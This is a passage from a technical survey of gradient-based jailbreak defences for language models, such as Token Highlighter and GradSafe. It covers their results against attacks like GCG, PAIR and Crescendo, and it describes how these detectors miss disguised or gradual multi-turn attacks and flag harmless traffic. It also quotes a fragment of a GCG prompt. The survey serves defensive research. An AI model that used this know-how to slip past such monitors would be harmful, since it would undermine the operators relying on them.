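Token Highlighter shrinks five tokens in this example even though the prompt contains no attack. It selects tokens by ranking their influence, so it would select the same five if every influence were a hundred times smaller. In the harmless prompts that Hu and colleagues examined, it typically highlighted punctuation marks or words such as "How", "What" and "Please". It highlighted similar tokens in harmful requests without a jailbreak.

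### What shrinking does inside the model

Llama models keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. Before a block reads the stream, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. The division removes almost all information about the vector's length. For example, (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become about (0.85, 1.13) before the weights are applied.

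Normalization rescales each embedding before the first attention block, so the block receives almost the same input whether or not soft removal has halved an embedding. The only difference comes from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The block's output is almost unchanged too, but the model adds it to a shorter embedding. For example, if the embedding is (2, 0) and the block adds (0, 1), the sum is (2, 1). If soft removal halves the embedding, the sum is about (1, 1), which points in a different direction.

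| β | Stream after the first block | Same vector scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.3 | (0.6, 1) | (0.51, 0.86) |

Later blocks read a vector that contains less of the token's own embedding and more of what the first block added. Some of the token's identity is still preserved, because the attention block has already read the embedding at full strength and may have copied that information to other positions.

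Hu and colleagues treat β = 0 as equivalent to deleting the token, which they call hard removal, but the two differ in a model with this normalisation. A zero vector stays zero, but the token keeps its position in the prompt and still receives a share of the attention, whereas deletion moves each later token one position earlier. A very small β also differs from zero, because normalisation restores most of the vector's length unless the vector is so short that the small constant in the normalisation dominates.

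Two methods for models that read both images and text remove tokens more completely than soft removal does. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) masks the image tokens with the highest gradient scores. *SafePTR* prunes harmful tokens at vulnerable layers and restores harmless features in later layers. Removing tokens at a chosen layer avoids the rescaling that weakens soft removal at the first block.

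### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, with 100 prompts each, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the replies were unsafe. To measure whether ordinary users would get worse answers, they used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. As a control, they also applied soft removal to randomly chosen tokens. All figures are percentages.

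| | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, highlighted tokens | Vicuna, random tokens | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, highlighted tokens | Llama-2, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87 | 14 | 49 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 89 | 1 | 72 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| PAIR | 48 | 27 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP | 63 | 38 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Many-shot | 66 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| AIM | 85 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
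| Average attack success | 73.0 | 14.2 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

On Vicuna, using the gradient to choose tokens clearly helps. Shrinking a random quarter of the tokens stopped few AutoDAN or AIM prompts, while shrinking the most influential quarter stopped nearly all of them. On Llama-2, only GCG succeeded often without a defence, and shrinking random tokens cut its success rate from 50% to 3%. Shrinking the most influential tokens cut it to 1%, which is only two fewer successful prompts. The Llama-2 results therefore provide almost no evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

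PAIR and TAP were the hardest attacks to stop. On Vicuna they kept 56% and 60% of their original success rates, possibly because they rewrite the harmful request as part of a story. By contrast, AIM puts the request unchanged at the end of a template, so weakening the template may leave a plain request that the model recognises and refuses. The many-shot result may be unusually good because Hu and colleagues built its 32 invented dialogues from GCG prompts, whose suffixes break easily.

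Hu and colleagues suggest that how much the method worsens answers to harmless prompts depends more on α and β than on which tokens it shrinks. The choice of tokens also had some effect on Vicuna, where the win rate fell by 7.4 points when the method shrank highlighted tokens and by 2.9 points when it shrank random ones. Tokens that influence the affirmative reply apparently also matter for answering ordinary questions.

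### How many tokens to shrink, and by how much

Hu and colleagues tried nine combinations of α and β on Vicuna. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, followed by the win rate. Without a defence, these were 73.0% and 77.2%.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 14.2 / 69.8 | 46.3 / 75.1 | 59.7 / 77.2 |
| α = 0.50 | 8.0 / 58.8 | 33.5 / 73.3 | 54.5 / 75.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 9.7 / 46.4 | 21.0 / 69.1 | 50.7 / 75.6 |

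Shrinking a few tokens strongly worked better than shrinking many tokens mildly. The (α, β) settings (0.25, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.4) gave nearly the same win rate, but the first let through a third fewer attacks. With β at 0.3, raising α above 0.25 reduced the win rate much more than it reduced successful attacks.

A small change in β can have a large effect. With α at 0.25, AIM succeeded 85% of the time at β = 0.4 and 5% at β = 0.3. This makes it risky to reuse one model's β for another. The value Hu and colleagues used for Llama-2, 0.5, would have given Vicuna little protection. They chose β for each model by balancing the same two measures they report, so the main results may be slightly optimistic.

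Combining soft removal with a safety instruction was more effective against attacks. Self Reminder, an earlier defence that tells the model to answer responsibly, reduced Vicuna's average attack success rate to 42.7% by itself. Adding Token Highlighter with β = 0.3 reduced it to 2.3%, but the win rate also fell, from 68.4% to 53.6%. The combination may block more attacks because soft removal weakens the attack and the instruction makes the model more likely to refuse what remains.

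Hu and colleagues didn't compare soft removal with deleting the same tokens. They cite earlier findings that deletion harms answers to ordinary questions, but the lowest β they tested was 0.2. Their closest comparison is Erase Check, which deletes up to a quarter of the tokens in as many as 50 different ways and uses the model to check whether any of the results is harmful. Its win rate on Vicuna was only 21.1%, and it still missed 41.7% of attacks. Hu and colleagues attribute the low win rate to false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how well Vicuna would answer prompts with missing tokens.

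### Tests on newer models

Hu, Chen and Ho, who developed Token Highlighter, later tested it on four newer models in *Attention Slipping* (2025). They collected GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts that had all succeeded without a defence. They kept α at 0.25 and set β to 0.5.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Win rate without defence (%) | Win rate with Token Highlighter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
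| Mistral-7B | 76 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| Average | 48 | 83.2 | 82.9 |

Token Highlighter stopped about half of the attacks at a mild setting of β, and the win rate barely fell. The researchers had tried β at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose the value that best matched the attack success rate of a new defence they were proposing. A lower β stopped more GCG attacks on all four models. The results support the method on newer models, but they aren't an independent replication.

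The study also suggests that soft removal works by restoring some of the attention on the harmful request. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the model's next step. During a GCG attack, attention on the request gradually declines. On Gemma-2, its median fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 of its level without the suffix. Soft removal reversed part of this decline, and more of it at lower values of β. This makes sense if the shrunken tokens belong to the attack, since attention weights add up to 1 and weakening those tokens leaves more for the request.

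Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM both restored attention to the request. SmoothLLM changes characters at random, so the restored attention doesn't show that Token Highlighter found the right tokens.

### The version in IBM's toolkit

IBM includes Token Highlighter in ICX360, a toolkit for explaining how a prompt affects a language model's output. According to *ICX360* (2025), this version can score tokens against any reply, including one the model has written. It then combines the token scores into scores for words, phrases or sentences.

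IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration notebook, covers the scoring but not soft removal. One example is a GCG prompt, taken from the Token Highlighter paper, that asks for "guidance on how to cause physical harm to others" and ends in a garbled suffix. On Qwen2.5-7B, the five highest-scoring words were all in the suffix, led by "componentfinite_.Redase" at 10.2 and "Sure" at 7.1. The next highest was "others", from the request, at 4.7. "Physical" and "harm" scored lowest, at 2.2 and 2.0.

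The ranking changes when the software scores phrases instead of words. The suffix's second half came first at 1.87, "Provide" came second at 1.64, and the phrase containing "componentfinite_.Redase" was only third. The two examples also combine token scores differently. Judging by the settings' names, the word scores average the norms of the gradients, while the phrase scores take the norm of the average gradient, in which opposing gradients cancel out. Anyone who uses the scores as an explanation should keep this setting fixed and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

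### Are the highlighted tokens the attack?

Hu and colleagues support their interpretation with a dozen example prompts. In the three GCG examples, every highlighted token was in the suffix. This is unlikely to be chance, since eight tokens picked at random from a 32-token prompt with a 20-token suffix would all fall in the suffix only about 1% of the time. But the suffix also comes last, and its tokens might have larger gradients because they are close to the reply. Adding a harmless suffix of the same length would test this.

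In the TAP examples, the highlighted parts included role-play instructions and the demand to begin with "Sure, here is". That demand usually repeats the harmful request, so the request and the wrapper are harder to tell apart there. IBM's notebook contains a role-play prompt in which a warrior must train recruits. The request, a question asking how to cause physical harm, scored 0.32, while the two wrapper sentences that set up the scenario scored 0.21 and 0.18.

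Beyond the examples, the best evidence is the comparison with random tokens on Vicuna, which shows that influential tokens matter more to an attack's success than random ones. It doesn't show which part of the prompt the influential tokens come from, because shrinking the words of a request can also prevent a harmful reply by obscuring what the user asked for. Llama Guard 2 would count both a refusal and a harmless misunderstanding as safe.

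A more direct test would be to label each token as part of the request or part of the wrapper and count the highlighted tokens in each group. Researchers could then delete only the highlighted wrapper tokens and see whether the model refuses. Hu and colleagues report neither measurement.

#### Gradients and real deletion

Influence measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding in the most sensitive direction, but soft removal makes a large change toward zero. Suppose token A has the embedding (0, 2) and the gradient (5, 0), while token B has the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (−1, 0). Token A has an influence of 5 and B an influence of 1, so the method selects A first. Halving A's embedding changes it by (0, −1), which is perpendicular to its gradient, so the predicted change in the loss is zero. Halving B's embedding changes it by (−1, 0), and the predicted loss rises by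 1. Shrinking B would therefore do more to discourage the affirmative reply.

Normalisation makes this mismatch common in Llama models. Changing an embedding's length barely affects the first block's input, so the part of the gradient that passes through that input is almost perpendicular to the embedding. This part mostly measures the effect of changing the embedding's direction, which soft removal can't do. It also grows as the embedding gets shorter, which can raise a token's rank for reasons unrelated to the attack. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding, as in the calculation for A and B, would better estimate the effect of shrinking. That estimate could still be far off for a large change, as the jump in AIM's success rate between β = 0.3 and 0.4 suggests.

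If a jailbreak makes "Sure, here is" almost certain, the token "Sure" contributes little to the gradient of the affirmation loss. Most of the gradient may then come from "I'd like", the next part of the fixed reply, because the model gives it a low probability. The influence would partly measure what makes the model choose "I'd" over "here". In practice, changing the reply to "Here is" barely affected the average attack success rate on Vicuna, which was 14.5% instead of 14.2%. Hu and colleagues tested only affirmative replies, so the same tokens might also be influential for a refusal or an unrelated sentence.

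#### Long, fluent prompts

Some jailbreak prompts may not depend on any small set of tokens. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define semantic jailbreaks as fluent prompts that cannot be neutralised by deleting a small set of tokens, because the attack lies in the meaning of the whole text. They tested a version of the Erase Check defence that removes tokens from the end of the prompt. Across six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 13.2% whether Erase Check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.3% without a defence.

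Their study didn't include Token Highlighter, which can select tokens anywhere in a prompt. Token Highlighter also shrinks a fixed share of the prompt's tokens, which would be 75 in a 300-token template. This may be why it worked so well against AIM and AutoDAN, which are also fluent. But the highlighted tokens are less useful as an explanation in such cases, because a reader would have to find the attack among 75 scattered tokens.

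### Adding a decision rule

The simplest way to turn Token Highlighter into a detector is to flag a prompt if the model refuses the altered version. The operator could also sample a reply to the original prompt and record whether the model refused only the altered version, which would help separate disguised requests from plain ones. This would resemble Gradient Cuff with one targeted change instead of many random ones. The operator would need to measure how often the detector flags harmless prompts, because AlpacaEval win rates don't distinguish refusals from poor answers.

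Setting a threshold on the influence scores themselves is less promising, because a successful jailbreak could have lower scores than a plain request that the model refuses. The jailbreak makes an affirmative reply more likely, and in the toy model from the first section, raising the probability of "Sure" from 0.119 to 0.953 would shrink the gradient with respect to the input from 0.881 to 0.047.

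Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector from the same influence score for a different problem. Their method, TRACE, protects systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, where an attacker may have planted several documents that support the same false answer. It works in two stages:

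1. Pair each of five retrieved documents with "Yes, the answer is:" and find the five most influential tokens, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. Keep any word or phrase that recurs in at least four documents.
2. Use that phrase as the target reply and compute the influences again. Raise an alert if an influential token recurs in at least three documents.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of harmless ones, averaged over three models and three datasets. When the researchers included punctuation, the false positive rate rose to 73%. Punctuation marks must therefore be among the most influential tokens in many harmless documents, as they were in Hu and colleagues' harmless prompts, so a detector based on influence needs some way to ignore them.

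TRACE also depends heavily on its recurrence rule, which detects agreement between documents whether or not the shared answer is false. In a small test with harmless documents that supported the same correct answer, the false positive rate was 39%. A single jailbreak prompt has no related documents to compare, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly.

When poisoning is rare, even a 13% false positive rate would make most alerts false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE only as a first screen and checking whatever it flags further.

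## Setting a threshold on real conversations and new models

An operator can set the threshold for most of these detectors the same way as for Gradient Cuff, by choosing an acceptable false positive rate on a sample of harmless prompts. This works only if later harmless prompts resemble the sample and the scores come from the same model. In a paper for a November 2026 workshop, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested how GradSafe performs when these conditions fail.

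### Scoring a conversation

GradSafe scores a single piece of text, so it needs a rule for conversations. Sheta and colleagues drop the model's replies and keep the user's turns. They join each turn to the few before it and score the result with GradSafe. With windows of up to three turns, a five-turn conversation gives five windows: turn 1, turns 1–2, turns 1–3, turns 2–4 and turns 3–5. The conversation's score is the highest of the five, so a single suspicious window is enough to flag it. A simpler variant joins all the user's turns and scores them once.

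The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and the protected model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There were two sets of harmless conversations:

- The synthetic set had 183 conversations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. Most had two user turns.
- The realistic set had 2,000 conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the lengths of the attacks. Of these, 740 had two or three user turns, 680 were of medium length and 580 were long.

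### A threshold that flagged nine in ten harmless conversations

Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold on the synthetic set and then applied it to WildChat.

| Harmless set | Text scored | ROC-AUC | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three-turn windows | 0.984 | 8.74 |
| WildChat | Three-turn windows | 0.761 | 90.85 |
| Synthetic | Whole conversation | 0.978 | 15.30 |
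| WildChat | Whole conversation | 0.738 | 90.65 |

The reported F1 implies that the three-turn threshold caught 525 of the 537 attacks and flagged 16 of the 183 synthetic conversations. When 2,000 harmless WildChat conversations replaced the synthetic ones, the threshold caught the same 525 attacks but also flagged 1,817 of the harmless conversations. Only 22% of its flags were correct, compared with 21% if it had flagged every conversation.

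The choice of threshold explains part of this. The threshold maximised F1 on a set in which attacks outnumbered harmless conversations by three to one. Flagging everything there already gives an F1 of 0.85, so the best threshold tends to be low. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate would have been higher and flagged fewer WildChat conversations. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell sharply.

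Conversation length may have contributed too, because keeping the highest score gives a long conversation more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless turn had an independent 5% chance of crossing it, the software would flag 10% of two-turn conversations and 30% of seven-turn ones. These extra chances can't be the main cause, because the variant that scores each conversation once did just as badly. Applying the synthetic threshold to only the 740 short WildChat conversations would show how much of the failure remains when length is similar.

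A manual check of the WildChat conversations found some jailbreak templates and role-play tests of the model's safety, which Sheta and colleagues kept because real traffic contains them. But these mislabelled conversations can't explain a false positive rate of 90.85%. Even if 200 of the 2,000 conversations were attacks and the detector had flagged them all, it would still have flagged 90% of the rest. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers from their own test, the results barely changed.

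Mislabelled rows matter more when an operator uses WildChat to set a strict threshold. A 1% false positive rate allows 20 flags in 2,000 conversations. If the 20 highest-scoring conversations are real jailbreaks, the threshold will be above all of them, and the detector will miss similar attacks later.

### Precision when attacks are rare

The best setting on WildChat scored each user turn separately and had a ROC-AUC of 0.810. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 50.8% of the attacks, while scoring the whole conversation caught 32.0%.

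If r is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of conversations that are attacks, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 conversations, the single-turn detector would catch 51 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Its precision would be about 0.5%, or one correct flag in 200. Jailbreaks make up 1.75% of ToxicChat messages. If attacks were that common among conversations, precision would be 8%.

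With one attack in 1,000 and the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05% for half the flags to be correct. GradSafe is far from this. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Llama-2, it caught 22% of single-prompt attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. At these rates, an operator could use a flag to trigger a second check, but if the operator blocked every flagged conversation, most of those blocked would be from ordinary users.

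### Why longer windows do worse

On Llama-3.1, an attacker who spread a request over several turns was harder to catch with more context, although more context should help. The table gives ROC-AUC against the WildChat conversations.

| Text scored | Human-written attacks, Llama-3.1 | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama-3.1 | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
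| Two turns | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| Three turns | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven turns | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Whole conversation | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline in the first column to dilution, in which harmless turns add gradient unrelated to the unsafe reference. Suppose an attack turn's gradient points exactly along the reference, and each added turn contributes a gradient of the same length that is perpendicular to all the others. The cosine between the total gradient and the reference falls from 1 to 0.71 with one added turn, 0.58 with two and 0.38 with six. The gradient of a joined text is a sum over token positions, so extra text does add terms, but it isn't simply the sum of the turns' separate gradients, because the model reads the turns together.

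Results by length are consistent with dilution. In conversations with seven or more user turns, scoring single turns gave a ROC-AUC of 0.862, and scoring the whole conversation gave 0.741. This gap of 0.12 is wider than the gap of 0.07 across all lengths.

Fifty-one crashed attack runs in the Crescendo experiment provide further support. For each, Sheta and colleagues stored only the original harmful request, as a one-turn conversation. A one-turn conversation gets the same score with any window size, so its rank among the WildChat conversations can change only if their scores change. The results with and without the 51 crashed runs imply that the ROC-AUC for these runs rose from 0.83 with single turns to 0.88 with seven-turn windows. Longer windows therefore lower the scores of harmless conversations as well. For the human-written attacks to drop in the ranking, their scores must fall even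 further.

Other results fit less well with the idea that the score responds mainly to the turn closest to the harmful goal. Direct requests state the goal openly, so they should be the easiest attacks to detect, but they had the lowest single-turn ROC-AUC of six tactics, at 0.762. Prompt injection had the highest, at 0.904. Qwen2.5 also shows no steady decline with longer windows, although its scores barely separate attacks from harmless conversations at any length.

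The three failed repairs described earlier also count against the simplest dilution explanation, that harmless turns only add unrelated gradient directions. If that were true, removing the directions typical of harmless conversations should have helped, but it made detection worse. Subtracting a score for the surrounding context also made detection worse. Attacks and ordinary conversation apparently share some gradient directions. Building the reference from multi-turn attacks didn't help either, which suggests, from a small sample, that the short reference prompts aren't the cause.

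A more direct test would be to take one attack turn, add harmless turns to it one at a time, and record the score after each addition.

### Attacks that escalate gradually

Sheta and colleagues ran the automated attack Crescendo on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the attacker's messages, and an automatic judge rated Llama-3.1's replies. The attack succeeded in 149 conversations, which had a median of three user turns.

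Scoring single turns separated these attacks from WildChat no better than guessing. With three-turn windows, a random successful attack scored above a random harmless conversation only 31% of the time. Crescendo had not been tuned against the detector, so an attacker could get this result without knowing about GradSafe. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then miss the human-written attacks.

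Sheta and colleagues point out that Crescendo's messages are formal and neutral, and often begin with historical or fictional questions. They also note that the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which the detector never reads. Real users, by contrast, often write emotional or alarming messages for harmless reasons.

Selecting successful attacks may also lower the scores. Crescendo backtracks when the model refuses, so a successful conversation consists mostly of turns the model answered. If GradSafe's score partly measures whether the model is about to refuse, as the single-prompt results suggested, these turns should score low. The human-written attacks came from an existing dataset and may include turns that Llama-3.1 would refuse. Running them against Llama-3.1 and comparing the scores of successes and failures would test this explanation.

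Length also complicates the comparison, because the WildChat sample matches the length of the human-written attacks, not the shorter Crescendo ones. If every turn's score came from the same distribution, a three-turn attack would outscore a seven-turn harmless conversation only three times in ten. This may explain some of the poor ranking, but not all of it, since scoring each whole conversation once still gave a ROC-AUC of only 0.316.

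Earlier tests on Llama-3 left open whether GradSafe misses disguised requests because of the disguise or because of the newer model. The crashed runs help answer this. On Llama-3.1, GradSafe had a single-turn ROC-AUC of 0.83 on the 51 plain requests, compared with 0.50 on the successful Crescendo conversations. The disguise therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the two groups contain different requests. GradSafe did no better against X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, in which several cooperating models plan and revise the conversation. It flagged 1% of those prompts in Wang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B.

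### A different model

Sheta and colleagues used the same reference prompts to build a new unsafe reference gradient and select new parameters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ROC-AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every window size. With the threshold from Llama-3.1, single-turn scoring flagged 83% of harmless conversations and whole-conversation scoring flagged 39%.

The ranking of the windows was also reversed on Qwen, with the whole conversation giving the highest ROC-AUC. This is weak evidence for scoring whole conversations on Qwen, because the 95% intervals for single turns (0.535 to 0.589) and whole conversations (0.567 to 0.616) overlap. At a false positive rate of 10%, whole-conversation scoring caught 9.7% of the attacks, which is no better than guessing, while single-turn scoring caught 14.5%. An operator who can accept at most 10% false positives would still do slightly better with single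 turns.

Xie and colleagues expected GradSafe's performance to depend on the model, because GradSafe relies on the model's safety training. But the failure may not extend to all Qwen models or to all gradient-based detectors. GradCoo, which ignores the signs of gradients, worked well on the short questions in XSTest with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and GradSafe worked well on a vision-language version of Qwen2.5.

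### How far this applies to the original GradSafe

Sheta and colleagues say they use GradSafe's scoring rule unchanged, but their formula is different. GradSafe computes a cosine for each slice and averages them, whereas their formula computes one cosine over all the selected parameters together, so slices with large gradients dominate. Suppose there are two slices, and the prompt's gradient and the reference both have length 10 on the first and length 1 on the second. If the cosines are 0 and 0.9, their average is 0.45, but the single cosine is 0.9/101, or about 0.009.

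This could be why their threshold on Llama-3.1 was 0.0205, compared with 0.25 in the original. The model is also different, and the loss covers the marker that separates the prompt from the reply as well as the word "Sure". The two thresholds are therefore on different scales and not interchangeable. In the original experiments, taking one cosine over the whole gradient reduced detection quality, but nobody has reported the same comparison using only the selected slices.

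Tehabsim and colleagues ran the official GradSafe code on Llama-2 and adapted it to three other models, so their results are a better guide to the original method. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly, a curated dataset, and then applied it to real users' messages. All figures are percentages.

| Protected model | False positives on ToxicChat | False positives on WildChat | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
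|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.8 | 9.6 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.0 | 18.6 | 85.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.4 | 28.6 | 75.4 | 35.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.0 | 25.8 | 74.4 | 41.0 |

The same problem appears, but it is much smaller than in the multi-turn study. With only 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could raise the false positive rate to about 9%, so the 7.8% on Llama-2 may not be a real shift. The rates on Mistral and Vicuna are far too high to be explained by chance. On those models, setting the threshold on real messages instead brought false positives back to about 5% but cut detection roughly in half, because much of the apparent detection at the Dolly threshold had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

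A threshold set on ToxicChat transferred better to WildChat, and vice versa, than a threshold set on Dolly did. An operator with no traffic of their own should therefore start with real user messages from elsewhere rather than curated instructions.

A threshold can also be too high. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, GradSafe flagged fewer than 1% of harmless benchmark prompts but missed 63% of attacks. A low false positive rate on one set of prompts also may not hold for another. The SafeQuant experiments implied that GradSafe blocked about a fifth of harmless exam questions on the same model.

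### Images and learned weights

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested GradSafe on three models that read both images and text. They used five attacks:

- MML splits an encrypted request between the image and the text.
- JOOD transforms the input into a form unlike the model's training data.
- HADES builds and alters images to carry the harmful content.
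- VAJM uses gradients to add small changes to an image.
- UMK does the same and also adds an optimised text prefix.

They also tested GradSafe-Adapt, which learns a weight for each slice, after training it on ToxicChat. The table gives ROC-AUC against 400 harmless prompts from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images.

| Attack | LLaVA, Zero | Qwen2.5-VL, Zero | Qwen2.5-VL, Adapt | CogVLM, Zero | CogVLM, Adapt |
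|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| JOOD | 0.858 | 0.915 | 0.357 | 0.452 | 0.544 |
| HADES | 0.969 | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.542 | 0.984 |
| VAJM | 0.768 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| UMK | 0.056 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.730 | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.755 | 0.892 |

The table leaves out GradSafe-Adapt on LLaVA because its published results match those of GradSafe-Zero to four decimal places on all five attacks. The match is probably a copying error, since learned weights would almost certainly change at least one figure.

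GradSafe-Zero did well on Qwen2.5-VL, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 for every attack. The multi-turn version failed on a text model of the same family and size. The tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but they show that the model family doesn't predict whether the method will work.

Learned weights improved detection on CogVLM but worsened it on Qwen2.5-VL, where ROC-AUC for JOOD fell from 0.915 to 0.357, while scores for the other four attacks stayed the same or rose slightly. Training on one kind of unsafe prompt can therefore cause a detector to usually rank another kind as safer than harmless prompts. An operator would have needed labelled JOOD examples to notice the drop.

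The choice of harmless prompts mattered here as well. When Liang and colleagues replaced SEED-Bench with prompts from MM-Vet2, a harder benchmark, GradSafe-Zero's average fell from 0.730 to 0.608 on LLaVA and from 0.755 to 0.637 on CogVLM. On Qwen2.5-VL it fell only from 0.953 to 0.940.

### A calibration procedure

These failures suggest the following procedure for an operator who wants to use a gradient-based detector:

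1. **Build the references on the protected model.** Compute a new unsafe reference gradient and select new slices for each model. Fix the system prompt, chat format, affirmative reply and window size, because changing any of them can change the scores. Compare single turns with longer windows at the false positive rate the service can accept, since ROC-AUC can favour a different window.
2. **Collect harmless conversations from the service's own traffic.** Read the highest-scoring ones and remove any real attacks before setting the threshold. Keep harmless questions that merely sound alarming, because detectors often flag them wrongly. For a 1% target, 1,000 conversations leave only about ten above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 10,000 conversations, the typical error falls to about 0.1 points.
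3. **Set thresholds by length.** If turns were independent, a 5% false positive rate per conversation would allow 2.5% per turn in a two-turn conversation but only 0.7% in a seven-turn one. Real turns are related, so measure the rate in each length group instead of relying on this calculation. In live use the final length is unknown, and the threshold has to depend on the number of turns so far.
4. **Measure false positives on later traffic.** Use conversations that played no part in steps 1 to 3, and report the rate for each length group.
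5. **Test on attack families that were not used to build the detector.** Include gradual multi-turn attacks, and check which ones actually succeed against the protected model. Report each family separately, and repeat the test at slightly higher and lower thresholds. On Llama-2, the activation-based detector MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, according to Tehabsim and colleagues.
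6. **Calculate the expected precision.** Use a realistic range for the share of attacks, such as one in 100 to one in 10,000, and decide whether a flag should block the conversation, trigger a second check or only add it to a list for review.
7. **Recalibrate after every model update and whenever the traffic changes.** A new group of users or a new feature can shift the harmless scores even if the model stays the same.

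## Computing cost and side-by-side comparisons

A detector has to check every prompt, and most prompts are harmless, so most of the computation and delay it adds comes from checking ordinary users' prompts. The number of operations, memory use and delay are separate measures, and a detector can be low on one and high on another.

### Operations for one prompt

For a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 500 tokens, the forward pass takes about 7 trillion operations. This is about 2 operations per weight per token, one to multiply the weight by an input and one to add the result to a sum. A full backward pass takes about 14 trillion operations. Half of these carry the error from the last layer back to the first, and the other half multiply errors by inputs to get the gradient for the weights.

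| Design | Passes | Operations (trillions) | Gradient to hold (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass detector | One forward | 7 | None |
| SafeQuant | One forward, backward through 5 of 32 blocks | 9 | 2 |
| Token Highlighter | One forward, errors only backward | 14 | Under 0.01 |
| GradSafe, selected slices | One forward, errors and 15% of the weight gradient | 15 | 2 |
| GradSafe, full gradient | One forward, one full backward | 21 | 14 |
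| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | One forward, two full backward | 35 | 14 |
| Gradient Cuff, shared reading | 11 prompts read, 110 replies | 154 | None |
| Gradient Cuff, separate calls | 110 prompts read, 110 replies | 847 | None |

SafeQuant needs less than half as many operations as GradSafe because its backward pass starts at the model's output and can stop after the last five of the 32 blocks. The forward pass still goes through all 32. SafeQuant then runs k-means on about a billion mask entries. Ten rounds take roughly 0.4 trillion operations, which is little work for a GPU, but on a CPU this step could take longer than the backward pass.

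Keeping only GradSafe's selected slices saves less, because they are spread throughout the model and backpropagation has to reach all of them. Token Highlighter needs no weight gradients. Gradient-Controlled Decoding needs only one forward pass for its two replies, since the model predicts "Sure" and "Sorry" at the same position.

The Gradient Cuff figures assume 50-token replies. The method samples ten replies to the original prompt and ten to each of ten shifted copies. The software can process each version of the prompt once and reuse the result for its ten replies, which cuts the total computation by more than 80%.

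### Memory

In 16-bit precision, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB, and so does their full gradient. GradSafe's stored reference takes up about 2 GB instead of another 14 GB because it needs only the selected slices. Software can also avoid holding a new prompt's full gradient by computing one block's gradient (about 0.4 GB), comparing it with the reference and discarding it before moving to the next block.

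The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. A Llama-2 block saves roughly 66,000 numbers per token, which comes to about 2 GB for 500 tokens and 32 blocks. A 4,000-token conversation needs about 17 GB, more than the weights take up. Stopping after five blocks cuts the memory needed to a sixth. Alternatively, the software can save only each block's input and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds 7 trillion operations for the 500-token prompt.

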